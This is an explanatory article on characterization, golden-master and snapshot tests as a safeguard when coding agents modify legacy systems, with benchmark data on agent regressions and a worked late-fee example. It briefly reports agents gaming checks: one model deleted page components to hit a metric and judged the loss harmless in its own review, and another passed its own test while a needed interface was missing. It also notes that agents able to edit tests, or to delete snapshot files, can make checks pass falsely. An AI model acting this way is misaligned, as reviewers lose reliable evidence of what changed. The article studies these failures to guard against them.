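# Characterization tests as a safeguard when AI agents modify legacy systems

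## What a characterization test is

A characterization test is an automated test that records what a program does now, whether or not that behavior is correct, and fails if a later edit changes it. Programmers write such tests mainly for legacy systems, meaning software still in use that is hard to change safely, usually because tests and documentation are missing. The name comes from Michael Feathers, a software consultant who taught the practice in *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004). Feathers wrote for human programmers, but coding agents, in which a language model edits files and runs commands by itself, now change old code too. One proposal for limiting the damage is to require characterization tests before an agent edits an old, poorly tested system.

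### Tests, oracles and regressions

Suppose an online shop charges 5 euros to ship any order under 50 euros and ships larger orders free, and a function called `shippingFee` works out the charge. The basic vocabulary of testing then looks like this:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | Code that runs part of a program and checks the result | Call `shippingFee(40)` and fail unless it returns 5 |
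| Test suite | A program's tests taken together, which one command usually runs | All 300 tests of the shop's ordering code |
| Test oracle | Whatever decides if an output is right | The shop's price list, which gives 5 euros for a 40-euro order |
| Regression | Behavior that worked before a change and is broken after it | A programmer adds express delivery, and ordinary 40-euro orders now ship free |
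| Silent regression | A regression that no test, error message or reviewer reports when the team accepts the change | No test covers small orders, and the shop learns about the free shipping from its accounts |

The hard part of writing a test is finding an oracle, a source for the correct answer. Calling `shippingFee(40)` is easy, but somebody has to know that the answer should be 5, and in an old system that person may have left years ago. In *Managing That Millstone*, an extract from his book in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, Feathers points out that tests can also detect change, and for that the old program's current behavior can serve as the oracle. He compares these tests to a vise, which holds most of the behavior still while the programmer works on one piece of it.

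In the book's first chapter, *Changing Software* (2004), Feathers lists the usual reasons to edit a program (adding a feature, fixing a bug, improving the design, using less time or memory) and observes that in every case the programmer wants to change a little behavior and preserve much more. But programmers often don't know how much of that existing behavior an edit puts at risk. In tangled code, an edit in one place can change behavior elsewhere, and without a test there, Feathers warns, "we might never know about it."

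### Feathers' account of legacy code

In the preface to *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, Feathers defines legacy code as "simply code without tests," regardless of its age or elegance. Without tests, a team that changes what its code does can't quickly check the outcome or tell whether the code is getting better or worse. Feathers says he has been criticized for this definition. In *Surviving Legacy Code with Golden Master and Sampling*, J. B. Rainsberger prefers "profitable code that we feel afraid to change." His definition adds the condition that the code is profitable, since a business loses little money when code that earns little breaks.

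Feathers later softened his position too. A blog post, *Is Michael Feathers backing out from his "Code without tests is bad code" statement?* (2019), quotes a 2011 reflection in which Feathers attributed the book's attitude partly to the times and partly to a consultant's natural fear. A consultant arrives knowing nothing about the code and can't assess the risk of a change, whereas people who have worked in it for years often can. That concession is fair for human teams, but a coding agent looks more like the consultant. It works from its instructions and whatever files it reads, usually without long experience of how the system behaves in use.

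The extract in Dr. Dobb's describes two ways to change code. In "Edit and Pray," which Feathers calls the industry standard, the programmer studies the code, changes it carefully, then runs the system and checks by hand for damage. In "Cover and Modify," the programmer first covers the code with tests, then uses them to detect damage. Manual checks do find bugs, but someone has to repeat them after every change, and Feathers found that people don't. Nearly every team Feathers had worked with that relied on manual testing had ended up far behind.

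Cover and Modify has a circular problem, which Feathers calls the Legacy Code Dilemma. Programmers need tests to change code safely, but they often have to change the code before they can add tests. Feathers' example is a class (a bundle of data and functions) that handles requests to update invoices. To test it, a programmer has to create an instance of the class, which requires a live database connection and a web-server component that is hard to build outside the server. Feathers solves this with two small edits. He passes the class only the list of invoice numbers it needs from the web-server component, and he makes it possible to replace the database with a stand-in.

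Both edits come before any test exists, so Feathers advises making them very conservatively, even if the code ends up a little uglier. The order of work is to identify the places to change, find places to test, break the dependencies, write the tests, and then make the intended change.

That deals with the mechanical half of the circle, but nobody may know what the tests should expect. With a characterization test, the programmer runs the code and makes whatever it produces the expected result. Feathers (2002), in an earlier paper also titled *Working Effectively With Legacy Code*, had already stated the principle that correct behavior is defined by what the code "did yesterday, not by any external standard of correctness." If the recorded output looks wrong, that is a separate issue to deal with later.

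### What is, and what should be

A specification test and a characterization test can look identical, but their expected values come from different sources. This difference becomes apparent as soon as the code has a fault.

Feathers' essay *Characterization Testing* includes a short function, `formatText`, which seems meant to strip HTML-like tags from text but does so in an ad hoc way. For the input `<b>bold</b> text`, a reader would expect `bold text`, but tracing the code by hand gives `boldtext`. When the function reaches the slash of a closing tag, it jumps ahead four characters, which is right for a two-letter tag but one too many for a one-letter tag, so it skips the space. A test written from a specification would expect `bold text` and fail today, whereas a characterization test would expect `boldtext`, pass today, and fail once someone fixed the function.

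The missing space is probably a bug. But in a milder case, where the function removes a bare `<>`, Feathers calls whether this is a bug a trick question, because the answer depends on who uses the function and what for. Early in Feathers' career, users complained about a bug fix because they had come to depend on the behavior it removed. On this view, a system in production "becomes its own specification." Chapter 13 of the book, excerpted in *Quote characterization tests* (2016), claims that in nearly every legacy system, actual behavior matters more than intended behavior.

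A failing specification test means that the program does not match the stated requirement, while a failing characterization test means only that the program's behavior has changed, and somebody still has to decide whether the change is good. Characterization tests therefore preserve old faults along with correct behavior. This may well be the right default for a system that people already rely on. It makes much less sense for one that has never gone into use, and Feathers says that programmers can often restructure such code with relative impunity, since no one knows yet if it is correct.

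### Golden master, approval and snapshot tests

Several other terms describe nearly the same practice, and writers disagree about how they differ. Bache and Rößler, in *Approval Testing* (2018), treat golden master and characterization tests as examples of approval testing, normally used for legacy code, and call snapshot testing another term for roughly the same thing. The distinctions are still useful because they concern how much a test stores and whether a person has approved what is stored.

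A golden master is a stored copy of a program's whole output, such as a complete invoice run, against which later output is compared. An ordinary characterization test may check only a single value. Bache and Rößler illustrate the advantage of storing everything with an airline booking system. A booking changes the database, the screen and the log files, and a programmer who writes individual checks has to think of each effect in advance, including things that should not happen. A golden master test reports every difference until someone marks a type of difference, such as a changed timestamp, to be ignored. It therefore also reports irrelevant differences, particularly at first.

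In an approval test, a person must also approve the output. When the output changes, the tool shows the difference, and someone approves the new version, rejects it or tells the tool to ignore such changes. According to *Approval Testing* (2025), a characterization test records existing behavior whether or not it is correct and flags anything doubtful, while an approval test records behavior only after the developer has accepted it as desired. An expected value that nobody has looked at is therefore a characterization, even if an approval tool stored it.

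Most web developers encounter characterization tests as snapshot tests. In Jest, a widely used JavaScript testing framework, the first run saves a text copy of the output (often a piece of a web page), and later runs compare their output against it. Jest's *Snapshot Testing* documentation says that a mismatch means either a bug to fix or a snapshot to update. One command regenerates every failing snapshot at once, which is convenient but risky because it records accidental changes as easily as intended ones. The same page warns against recording buggy behavior this way.

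*On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how much such tests catch. The study identified 340 popular JavaScript projects with snapshot tests and, where the tools would run, planted small faults in the code. Full test suites detected about 1.3 times as many faults as the same suites without their snapshot tests. Some gain is to be expected, since adding tests to a suite rarely makes it catch less. Popular projects with working test suites are also far from the worst case of legacy code. Even with the snapshots, the median suite caught only 36.5% of the planted faults. In the accompanying survey of 60 practitioners, 28.3% named the difficulty of reviewing large result sets as a problem, which matters whenever people are relied on to read the differences.

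### Why a coding agent needs tests twice

A coding agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, describes the one used by the company's agent Codex. The agent program sends the language model a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a request to use a tool, such as running a command, or a final message, which ends the loop. After a tool request, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single task can take hundreds of these rounds.

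The model thus decides when the work is done. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude Code also stops when Claude judges the task complete or needs more context. In the post's example, a user asks for a "like" button. Claude reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and "hands back something it believes works," which a person then checks.

Tests enter this process at two points, first as feedback inside the loop. For example, an agent might add express delivery to the shop and break the fee for small orders. If a test covers small orders, the next run prints that it expected 5 and got 0. That line goes into the prompt, and the model has a chance to fix the error before any person sees it. Anthropic notes that the more quantitative the checks are, the easier it is for Claude to verify its own work. Speed also matters, because the agent may run the tests after every few edits.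 According to Dr. Dobb's, 30,000 tests take close to an hour at a tenth of a second each, and five to ten minutes at a hundredth of a second each.

The second point comes after the loop ends, when the agent's changes usually reach a human reviewer as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes to be reviewed before merging. The reviewer sees which lines changed and whether the tests passed. For a large change to unfamiliar code, the test result may be the best evidence that everything else still works.

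Both protections fail in untested code. If no test covers small orders, the model gets no test feedback about the free shipping, and the reviewer sees a passing suite that doesn't check the code that broke. An agent that can edit the tests can also make both its own feedback and the reviewer's evidence unreliable.

### The proposal

It follows fairly directly that no coding agent should edit untested legacy code until characterization tests have recorded what that code does now. freeCodeCamp's *Characterization tests before refactoring legacy code* describes the aim as "to make behavior visible" before changing the code, and a team can still accept a difference once it has seen it. This proposal leaves open who writes the tests. In 2002, Feathers was already eager to try generating them automatically, because he thought machine-made cases could guard existing behavior even if nobody wanted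 to keep them permanently.

The rule, read strictly, conflicts with the Legacy Code Dilemma because some code must be edited before any test can reach it. A workable version must either allow a few conservative edits of the kind Feathers describes or record the behavior further out in the system, where no edit is needed.

The case for the rule also rests so far on a consultant's experience. Feathers drew the techniques from years of client work and, because of nondisclosure agreements, illustrated the book with made-up examples. His experience is respectable evidence about human teams, but it is not a measurement, and it concerns programmers who wanted accurate results from their tests. For agents, the proposal raises three questions. Can tests record the old behavior well enough to catch the regressions that matter? Will the tests stay intact while an agent works on the code? And do they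 reduce the harm agents do?

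## How often coding agents break behavior they were not asked to change

Requiring characterization tests is worthwhile only if agents break old behavior fairly often and a project's existing tests would miss much of the damage. Several studies from 2026 measure how often agents cause such regressions, using roughly the same method. Researchers run a set of tests before and after the agent's change, and count a test that passed before but fails afterward as a regression. This method finds only the regressions that some test detects, so the evidence on silent ones is mostly individual examples.

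*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a model that was asked to stop the layout of a website's pages from shifting while keeping the visible elements, styling and analytics. It reduced the shifting to zero on every page, partly by deleting two components. In its final review, the model judged the deletion harmless because some of the components' styling now existed elsewhere in the code. The layout-shift measurement did not reflect the loss, and so far only the model itself had reviewed the change.

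### Damage from a single change

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gave seven agents 199 tasks on a single project, nearly all of them requests for new features. The project, Scorch, is a Python framework of about 11,000 lines for computing with large arrays of numbers. Its test suite is unusually good. Most tests run an operation on random inputs and compare the answer with a trusted reference, usually the PyTorch library. The agents also wrote tests for their own features, and a task counted as passed only if every old and new test passed.

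The table sorts the 199 tasks by outcome for each agent. "Claude 4.7" means Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, and "Codex 5.5" means Codex running GPT-5.5.

| Agent | All tests passed | At least one old test broke | Old tests intact, but a new one failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.7% | 27.1% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.7 | 64.8% | 16.1% | 19.1% |
| Codex 5.3 | 36.2% | 28.1% | 35.7% |
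| Codex 5.4 | 38.7% | 36.7% | 24.6% |
| Codex 5.5 | 58.8% | 23.6% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 31.7% | 44.7% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3 | 22.1% | 45.2% | 32.7% |

The newer Claude agent broke old tests much less often than its predecessor. Codex's pass rate rose with every version, but version 5.4 broke old tests more often than 5.3 or 5.5.

The last column shows how both can be true. An agent can fail a task because the new feature doesn't work or because something old stopped working, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish between them. Between Codex 5.3 and 5.4, the number of tasks that failed only on new tests fell by 22, while the number with a broken old test rose by 17. The agent therefore passed five more tasks even though it broke old tests in more tasks than before. A team that chooses a model by its pass rate could easily miss that increase.

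In 19 of Codex 5.5's failures, every test the agent had written passed, but an old test failed. Without the old suite, those 19 changes, nearly one task in ten, would have looked finished.

These rates come from one codebase, Scorch, which is demanding because a small mistake in its shared compiler code can spread to many operations. The prompts also told the agents not to run the test suite, which would presumably have helped them catch some of the damage. On real-world software issues, *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) reports a regression rate of only 6.08% for two small open-weight models, before any attempt to lower it.

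Cleanup work is closer to what teams do with legacy systems. *RepoClean* (2026) tested seven models on removing obsolete code. In 113 of the tasks, at least one of the test files used for grading passed at the start. All seven models made some of these files fail, in a total of 115 runs. In 72 of those runs, the model also made a failing file pass. In one example, the agent's own test of its cleanup passed even though an interface the project still needed was missing.

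### Twenty requests in a row

Teams rarely give an agent just one task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) turns the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. The agent receives one request at a time, edits the project and decides when to submit. Each new request starts a new conversation, but the code stays as the previous request left it. After each submission, hidden tests check whether the code satisfies the new and earlier requests and preserves the project's original behavior, but the agent never receives the results.

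A regression here is a test that passed on the code the agent received and fails on the code it submitted. Cuadron and Gupta call these tests protected. They no longer require a test to pass once the human developers have changed the behavior it checks, so an agent is not penalized for making a change the request calls for.

Of the ten models, which included some of the newest available, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest regression rate, with at least one regression in 22.9% of its attempts at a chain. Kimi K3 had the highest, at 42.8%. Newer models generally did better. Claude Opus's rate fell from 42.4% in version 4.8 to 28.1% in version 5 and 22.9% in version 5.5. The risk for a single request is much smaller. In their first attempts, the models broke a protected test in 1,403 of 55,545 graded requests, about 2.5%.

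Here, too, agents with similar completion rates can differ in how often they cause regressions. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash completed almost the same share of chains (51.5% and 51.1%), but they caused regressions in 40.5% and 30.1% of chains, respectively. The completion rate reflects only the code after the last request, so an agent can break something at request 5, repair it at request 7 and still complete the chain. In a live system, users would have had the broken version between those requests.

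Cuadron and Gupta also had a language model read all 4,787 failures from the first attempts and label the cause of each. For each of the ten models, regression was the most common label for the first failure in a chain, at 37% to 55%. First failures are informative because all earlier work is still correct at that point. Regressions made up only 19% of later failures and 28% of failures overall.

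Of the 1,329 failures labeled as regressions, 1,251 involved a failed protected test. In the other 78, no protected test failed, but the agent had broken old behavior that only the new request's hidden test happened to exercise. These 78 cases are the closest thing in the data to silent regressions. There may be others that no test exercised.

The agents mostly broke their own earlier work. In 1,111 of the 1,251 cases, the tests that failed belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, and in 126 cases only the project's original tests failed. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators, which are Python's way of wrapping extra behavior around a function. It searched the project's history for older uses it should preserve and found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit." The model had added them itself at request 8, in a conversation it could no longer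 access. It concluded that there was nothing to preserve and redesigned them, and two tests from request 8 failed.

The agents broke fairly little of the old code's behavior, but this may not be reassuring for legacy systems. The agents could run the project's original tests, while the tests for earlier requests stayed hidden. They ran at least one test before 97% of their submissions, so it is quite possible that the old behavior survived better because the agents could test it. Later requests may also touch recently written code more often, and the published counts don't separate these two explanations.

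### Failures that may be the benchmark's fault

The first judge model attributed a third of the 4,787 failures to possible faults in the benchmark rather than to the agent. A language model had written each request's specification from the developers' tests, and such a specification can omit something a test requires. An agent may then meet the whole specification and still fail. A test can also contradict its specification, or the specification may be ambiguous.

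Cuadron and Gupta gave these cases, along with a few that had no label, to a second judge model, which reran the code. Of the 1,733 cases, it confirmed 795 as test errors, reassigned 743 to the agent, including 157 regressions, and left 195 undecided. After these corrections, regressions make up 31% of all failures and 48% of first failures, while the benchmark caused about one in six failures. Of the 1,733 suspect requests, 1,679 were possible to satisfy, since another model or attempt had passed them when it started from correct code.

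The exact shares are uncertain because two judge models chose the same label only 55% of the time in an earlier comparison, and no human relabeled these cases. But the count of broken protected tests doesn't depend on a judge and comes to 29% of the failures, so the overall size of the problem seems about right.

### How the damage accumulates

Even a small risk per request adds up. If an agent has a 3% chance of a first failure at each request, whether a regression or an unfinished task, about 54% of 20-request chains (0.97^20) will have no failures. Cuadron and Gupta found that a constant failure rate predicts the actual share to within three percentage points for all ten models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, completed 55.7% of its chains without a failure on the first attempt.

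*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same kind of problem in March, with older models. Its 100 tasks come from 68 Python repositories, and each covers an average of 233 days and 71 commits of real development. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent edits the code, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds. Most of the 20 models tested avoided regressions entirely in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in more than half. As in TensorBench, the editing agent was told not to run tests.

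It is less clear whether agents do more damage as they continue working. In SWE-CI, regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, and for 11 of the 20 each regression affected less of the test suite. These majorities are too small to be strong evidence of either trend.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) offers a better test of accumulation because it gives the same agent the same task twice, starting once from human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. It uses 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three maintenance tasks in their historical order, and the comparison covers the second and third. Five coding systems attempted the tasks, each with two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash).

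The agents' success rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. If all tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. No combination of system and model fully resolved all three tasks in more than 24% of its episodes.

That 24% reflects failures to solve tasks as well as regressions. Apart from one much weaker system, the agents solved only about half of the first tasks, so many episodes failed before the agent had built anything it could break. The runs on the developers' code isolate regressions better, because every earlier test passed at the start. Leaving out one combination that solved very few tasks, the agents solved the new task but broke an earlier test in 10.5% to 14% of these runs. That is between a fifth and a third of the runs in which they solved the new task.

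Failures tended to stay in the code once they were introduced. In 68% of the later tasks, the agent started from its own code with earlier tests already failing, and only 1.9% of those tasks ended with all tests passing. In one project, an agent wrote a parsing function that dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines. The hidden tests failed, but the agent never saw them. For its next task, it read its own faulty code, reused the method and failed again. The same agent solved that second task when it started from the developers' code.

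Agents' later failures don't seem to happen because their code is hard to build on. Pan and colleagues found that when the inherited code passed all earlier tests, agents did about as well building on their own code (56.6%) as on developers' code (54.3%). This suggests that using tests to catch failures before the next task starts could prevent most of the later ones.

The amount of detail in the check's feedback also matters. Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair the code. This raised the share of completed chains by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. But it also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points, since the agents didn't know what was wrong. In tests with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, one round of feedback that named the failing tests helped as much as about three rounds that reported only the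 failure.

### How much existing tests could notice

If a project's own tests would catch most regressions, new characterization tests would add little. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) looked at pull requests that five coding agents made to open-source projects. Their coverage analysis used 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests, all merged and from projects they could build and run. They removed the agents' own test changes, ran the remaining tests and recorded which added lines those tests executed.

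The existing tests executed 61.5% of the added lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. They executed none of the added lines in 64.8% of the Python pull requests, so a passing test run on those pull requests is no direct evidence about the new code.

Among pull requests that included test changes, the agents' tests raised coverage from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But coverage rose in only a minority of these pull requests, and about half of all the agents' pull requests that changed program code changed no test files. Coverage was lowest in error-handling code, where tests missed more than 80% of the added lines inside error-catching blocks in both languages, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines.

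Coverage of this kind is a rough guide to what tests would detect, partly because a test can execute a line without checking the result. For example, a test that calls `shippingFee(40)` without checking the result covers the calculation but still passes if the fee drops to zero. In the snapshot study by Fujita and colleagues, the median suite missed most of the planted faults.

The measure also applies only to added lines, so it would not detect the removal of the two page components. It would also miss breakage in unchanged code that depended on the old behavior, which is where Feathers expected the trouble in tangled systems.

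The figures are too pessimistic in another respect, because existing tests can't be expected to run a feature that didn't exist when they were written. Among the Python pull requests that included tests, existing tests covered 18.3% of the added lines for new features, 36.4% for bug fixes and 42.9% for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). The refactoring figure is probably the most relevant to legacy work, but it comes from only 44 pull requests, and it still means that existing tests missed more than half of the added lines.

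### Why legacy systems may fare worse

Projects got into the regression benchmarks largely because they had working tests. Chen and colleagues accepted only repositories with unit tests, more than 500 GitHub stars and at least three years of active maintenance. Pan and colleagues required tests that run locally and a commit within the past year, and their median project has just 1,744 lines of Python. Cuadron and Gupta built requests only from stretches of history in which developers had changed tests and code together. Yan and Kjolstad chose Scorch partly for its tests. These conditions make the measurements possible but exclude most of what Feathers would call legacy code.

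The number of silent regressions depends on how often agents break something and how many of those breaks go unnoticed. In a project like Scorch, a break usually makes an old test fail, and someone can reject or repair the change. In a system without tests, the same break causes no test failure, so a team could record a regression rate near zero while suffering the same damage or worse.

Even fairly good tests miss some faults. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that the held-out tests for a set of benchmark tasks detected 77.1% of 1,962 small deliberate faults. The regression counts in these studies are therefore probably too low, even for well-tested projects.

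Agents also seem likely to break things more often in tangled, undocumented legacy code, but none of these studies measured this. They cover small and medium Python projects almost exclusively, and the rate for a 30-year-old payroll system in another language could be higher or lower.

Two of the benchmarks told agents not to run tests, and the other two hid many of the tests used for scoring. These conditions are fairly close to those in an untested legacy system, where an agent has no tests to run. In a well-tested project, an agent can run the whole suite and fix what it broke before anyone sees the change, so the rate of accepted regressions should be lower than in the benchmarks.

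## Recording what the old code does now

An agent working in an untested system has no suite to run, so somebody has to build one first, with the old program as the oracle. The order of the work matters, because an expected value taken after the agent's first edit may record the agent's mistake. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Mark the code that the planned change can affect.
2. Find a place where a test can take control of that code without editing its logic.
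3. Choose inputs.
4. Run the code and store the results.
5. Remove whatever varies from run to run.
6. Break the code on purpose and check that each test fails.
7. Commit the tests before the agent starts.

### A late fee that changes by a cent

Suppose a billing system contains this Python function, which works out the fee on an overdue balance. All amounts are in cents.

```python
def late_fee(balance_cents):
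    if balance_cents < 500:
        return 0
    return balance_cents * 15 // 1000
```

The fee is 1.5% of the balance, balances below $5.00 are exempt, and the `//` operator cuts off any fraction of a cent. Nobody remembers if the cutting was deliberate. A team asks an agent to tidy the function, and the agent gives the two numbers names and switches to Python's standard rounding:

```python
LATE_FEE_RATE = 0.015
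MINIMUM_BALANCE = 500

def late_fee(balance_cents):
    if balance_cents < MINIMUM_BALANCE:
        return 0
    return round(balance_cents * LATE_FEE_RATE)
```

The new version is easier to read, and it charges one cent more on about half of all balances. Suppose the team had recorded two results from the old code beforehand:

```python
def test_late_fee_on_133_37():
    assert late_fee(13337) == 200

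def test_late_fee_on_133_70():
    assert late_fee(13370) == 200
```

The first test still passes. The exact fee on $133.37 is $2.00055, which comes to $2.00 whether the code cuts or rounds. On $133.70 the exact fee is $2.0055, so the old code charges $2.00 and the new code $2.01. The testing tool pytest reports the second test's failure like this:

```
>       assert late_fee(13370) == 200
E       assert 201 == 200
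E        +  where 201 = late_fee(13370)
```

Both tests run the same lines of the function and took the same effort to write. Only one detects this change, and the only reason is that the tests use different balances.

### Marking what the change can reach

A programmer who tries to record everything a legacy application does will probably never finish. freeCodeCamp recommends choosing one business capability and tracing it through the system. In its example, generating an invoice starts with a web request, followed by a tax calculation, a database write, a PDF and an email. The programmer then lists what could change along that path, such as the tax, the invoice number, the stored record, the fields in the PDF, the recipient and the behavior on errors. The guide suggests deciding what belongs on the list by asking whether someone outside the function could notice the difference.

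The trace has to cover the code that calls a function as well as the code it calls. `late_fee` calls nothing, but a billing run, a customer web page and a yearly report may all call it. Tools can find many of these links by listing which parts of a program refer to which others. They tend to miss connections through shared data, such as a report that reads fees from a database table without calling the function. To find those, someone has to search for the table's name or ask the people who use the report.

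If time is short, tests for the riskiest code come first. In *Before You Let an Agent Touch Your Code, Write the Tests*, Johnson describes inheriting a business application with no automated tests and writing tests for the parts that handled money, orders and user data before letting an agent edit anything. The suite eventually grew to more than 2,700 tests. Johnson reports being much more confident in the agent's changes as a result, but did not count regressions before and after.

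### Finding a seam

A test can call `late_fee` directly because the function needs only a number. Much legacy code also needs a live database, a clock or another company's server, which the test has to replace. It can do this at what Feathers calls a seam in *The Seam Model* (2004), the fourth chapter of his book. A seam is a place where a programmer can change what the program does without editing the code there. The programmer chooses which behavior to use somewhere else, at the seam's "enabling point."

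One of Feathers' examples is a C function, `account_update`, that writes to a database by calling `db_update`. Near the top of the file, he adds one line that loads extra definitions. When the team builds the program for testing, those definitions replace every call to `db_update` with code that saves the account number and the item in two variables. The text of `account_update` stays the same, the production version still writes to the database, and a test can inspect the variables to see what the function would have written. The enabling point is a build setting named `TESTING`, which turns the replacement on.

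In this example, `account_update` can write twice, first to the customer's account and then to a master account, and the two variables keep only the latest call. A test that reads them would always get the master account, so an agent could swap the two branches that choose the customer's item without making the test fail. A stand-in should keep a list of all the calls. Feathers does this in a later example, where a substitute graphics library stores every drawing command in a queue.

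Feathers calls that substitute library a link seam, since the team swaps the library when it builds the program. Object-oriented languages offer a more convenient kind, the object seam, where a test passes in an object that has the same methods as the real one but only records what it receives. This works only if the code accepts the object from outside. If a method creates its own database connection, a test can't replace the connection unless someone edits the method.

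In that case, somebody has to either make one of the small, untested edits that the Legacy Code Dilemma requires or record behavior at the boundary of the whole system. A person should probably make the edit or review it separately, because it is the only change in the procedure made without a recording to check it against.

The team also has to choose how much of the system each test covers. A test of one small helper inside a 300-line invoice method protects very little, while a test of the entire production system may be too slow to run often. freeCodeCamp recommends the smallest boundary that still gives confidence for the planned change. The boundary should also be one that the change will leave in place. Tests tied to private helper functions, or to the exact order of internal calls, will fail as soon as the agent reorganizes the code, even if every customer gets the same invoice as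 before.

### Choosing inputs

Test inputs can come from production records, from boundary values of the rules in the code, or from a generator. Each source catches changes that the others are likely to miss.

| Source | In the late-fee example | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production records | Last month's overdue balances | Changes to cases that occur in practice, including odd ones nobody would invent | Cases that did not occur in the sample, such as year-end runs or rare errors |
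| Boundary values | $4.99, $5.00 and $5.01 | Shifts in a threshold | Thresholds the test writer did not notice, and changes far from any threshold |
| Generated combinations | 5,000 random balances | Changes that affect many inputs | Changes that affect one exact value |

The late fee shows how large these differences can be. Since rounding changes the fee on about half of all balances, ten random ones would miss the agent's edit only about once in a thousand times. But suppose the agent had instead changed `<` to `<=`, so that a balance of exactly $5.00 became exempt. If the generator picks 5,000 whole-cent balances at random up to $1,000, it has only about a 5% chance of including $5.00. A single boundary test detects that change every time. (The test at $5.00 also happens to detect the rounding, because the exact fee is 7.5 cents, but nobody should count on such luck.)

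Old behavior often looks wrong at boundary values. In a discount function from a freeCodeCamp guide, an order of 5,000 gets no discount and an order of 5,001 gets 10% off. The test should record a discount of zero for 5,000, even if a reader suspects that the author meant to include it. The guide also recommends trying zero, negative numbers, missing values, unknown statuses and duplicate identifiers. When nobody knows whether a result is intended, it recommends putting words such as "in the current implementation" in the test's name.

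Codurance's *Testing legacy code with Golden Master* (2012) suggests generating a few thousand random cases from a fixed random seed, so that every run uses the same inputs. Another approach is to list a few values for each parameter and run every combination. ApprovalTests.cpp's *Testing Combinations* shows how to do this with one function call. Sample code by Emily Bache (2024) applies this approach to a well-known practice exercise about a shop's stock. With four item names, six values for the days left to sell and five for quality, one test covers 120 cases. The lists include neighboring values such as 5 and 6, 10 and 11, and 49 and 50, so the test also covers boundary values. The number of cases multiplies quickly, however, and ten values for each of six parameters would make a million.

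A common rule is to keep adding inputs until every branch of the code has run, which Eficode's *Approvals and Mutation Testing* suggests for code that nobody understands. This is a reasonable minimum, but balances of $1.00 and $133.37 run both branches of `late_fee` and still miss the rounding. The tests therefore also need a check of which code changes they would detect.

Version control keeps the old program, so after the agent's edit the team can run both versions on fresh inputs and compare the outputs. This means the team doesn't have to think of every input in advance. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that such comparisons expose differences that existing test suites miss. It also warns that passing tests are evidence only about the behavior tested, not proof that two programs are equivalent.

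### Storing the results

In Feathers' recipe, the programmer finds the expected value by running the code rather than reading it. The programmer first writes an assertion that they know is false. A test containing `assert late_fee(13370) == -1` fails with the message `assert 200 == -1`, and the programmer then replaces the -1 in the test with 200.

Both people and models can make mistakes when they work out what code does by reading it. In an example from freeCodeCamp, the code gives a discount to customers whose age is greater than 65, but a language model may write a test that expects the discount at 65 because such rules usually work that way. The error is harmless if somebody runs the new test on the old code, since the test fails immediately, but it becomes dangerous if the model then changes the code to make the test pass.

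The simplest stored result is a single assertion, like those in the late-fee tests. It identifies the exact value that changed, and its name can explain why the value matters, but it checks only that value.

A golden master checks everything the program prints, so it raises more false alarms. In the survey by Fujita and colleagues, 21.7% of respondents named false alarms as a problem. A golden master also checks only what reaches the stored output, so if the invoice run doesn't print the fee rate, a wrong rate that happens to give the same totals will pass.

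The evidence favors using both forms. In the 51 projects where Fujita and colleagues could plant faults, a median of 9.5% of the faults were detected only by snapshot tests, 9.9% only by other tests, and 12.4% by both. Part of this split may reflect where developers chose to put each kind of test rather than what each kind can detect. The other tests detected a much larger share of arithmetic faults (a median of 31.6%, against 1.5% for snapshots), which would matter for billing code. But the median project had only five such faults, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For `late_fee`, a sensible combination would be a few assertions around $5.00 and one golden master of several thousand balances.

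Teams using a golden master should also check what happens when the stored file is missing. Jest's main snapshot function then stores a new snapshot and compares nothing, so if an agent deletes the file, the next run records the new behavior and passes. CS SYD's *Golden tests* (2023) describes a safer design, in which the test fails if the file is missing and the tool offers to create it.

### Database writes, messages and other side effects

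Many legacy functions do their main work through side effects and return little useful information. In one freeCodeCamp example, canceling an order changes its status, saves it, releases the reserved stock and writes an entry in an audit log. A test that checks only the returned status would still pass if an agent removed the last two steps, even though stock would stay reserved for canceled orders.

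To record these effects, the test replaces the stock system and the log with stand-ins at a seam and checks what they received. The same method works for a payment provider. The stand-in records the amount, currency and customer, then returns a fixed payment number so that the rest of the function can run. Such a test detects changes to the request that the program sends, but not whether the real provider would reject that request. The team needs some tests against the provider's own test environment to check that.

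Tests can use either a stand-in for the database or a real, disposable one. The stand-in is faster, but a real database also checks the queries and enforces its own rules. The real database should be the same product that runs in production. Johnson's application used MySQL, but its tests originally ran on SQLite, a simpler database with different rules for dates and for links between tables. Some tests broke when Johnson switched them to MySQL, so they had been recording behavior that users never got. The MySQL suite takes 10 to 20 minutes, which is too long to wait after every few edits, so an agent would have to run a relevant subset as it works and the full suite at the end.

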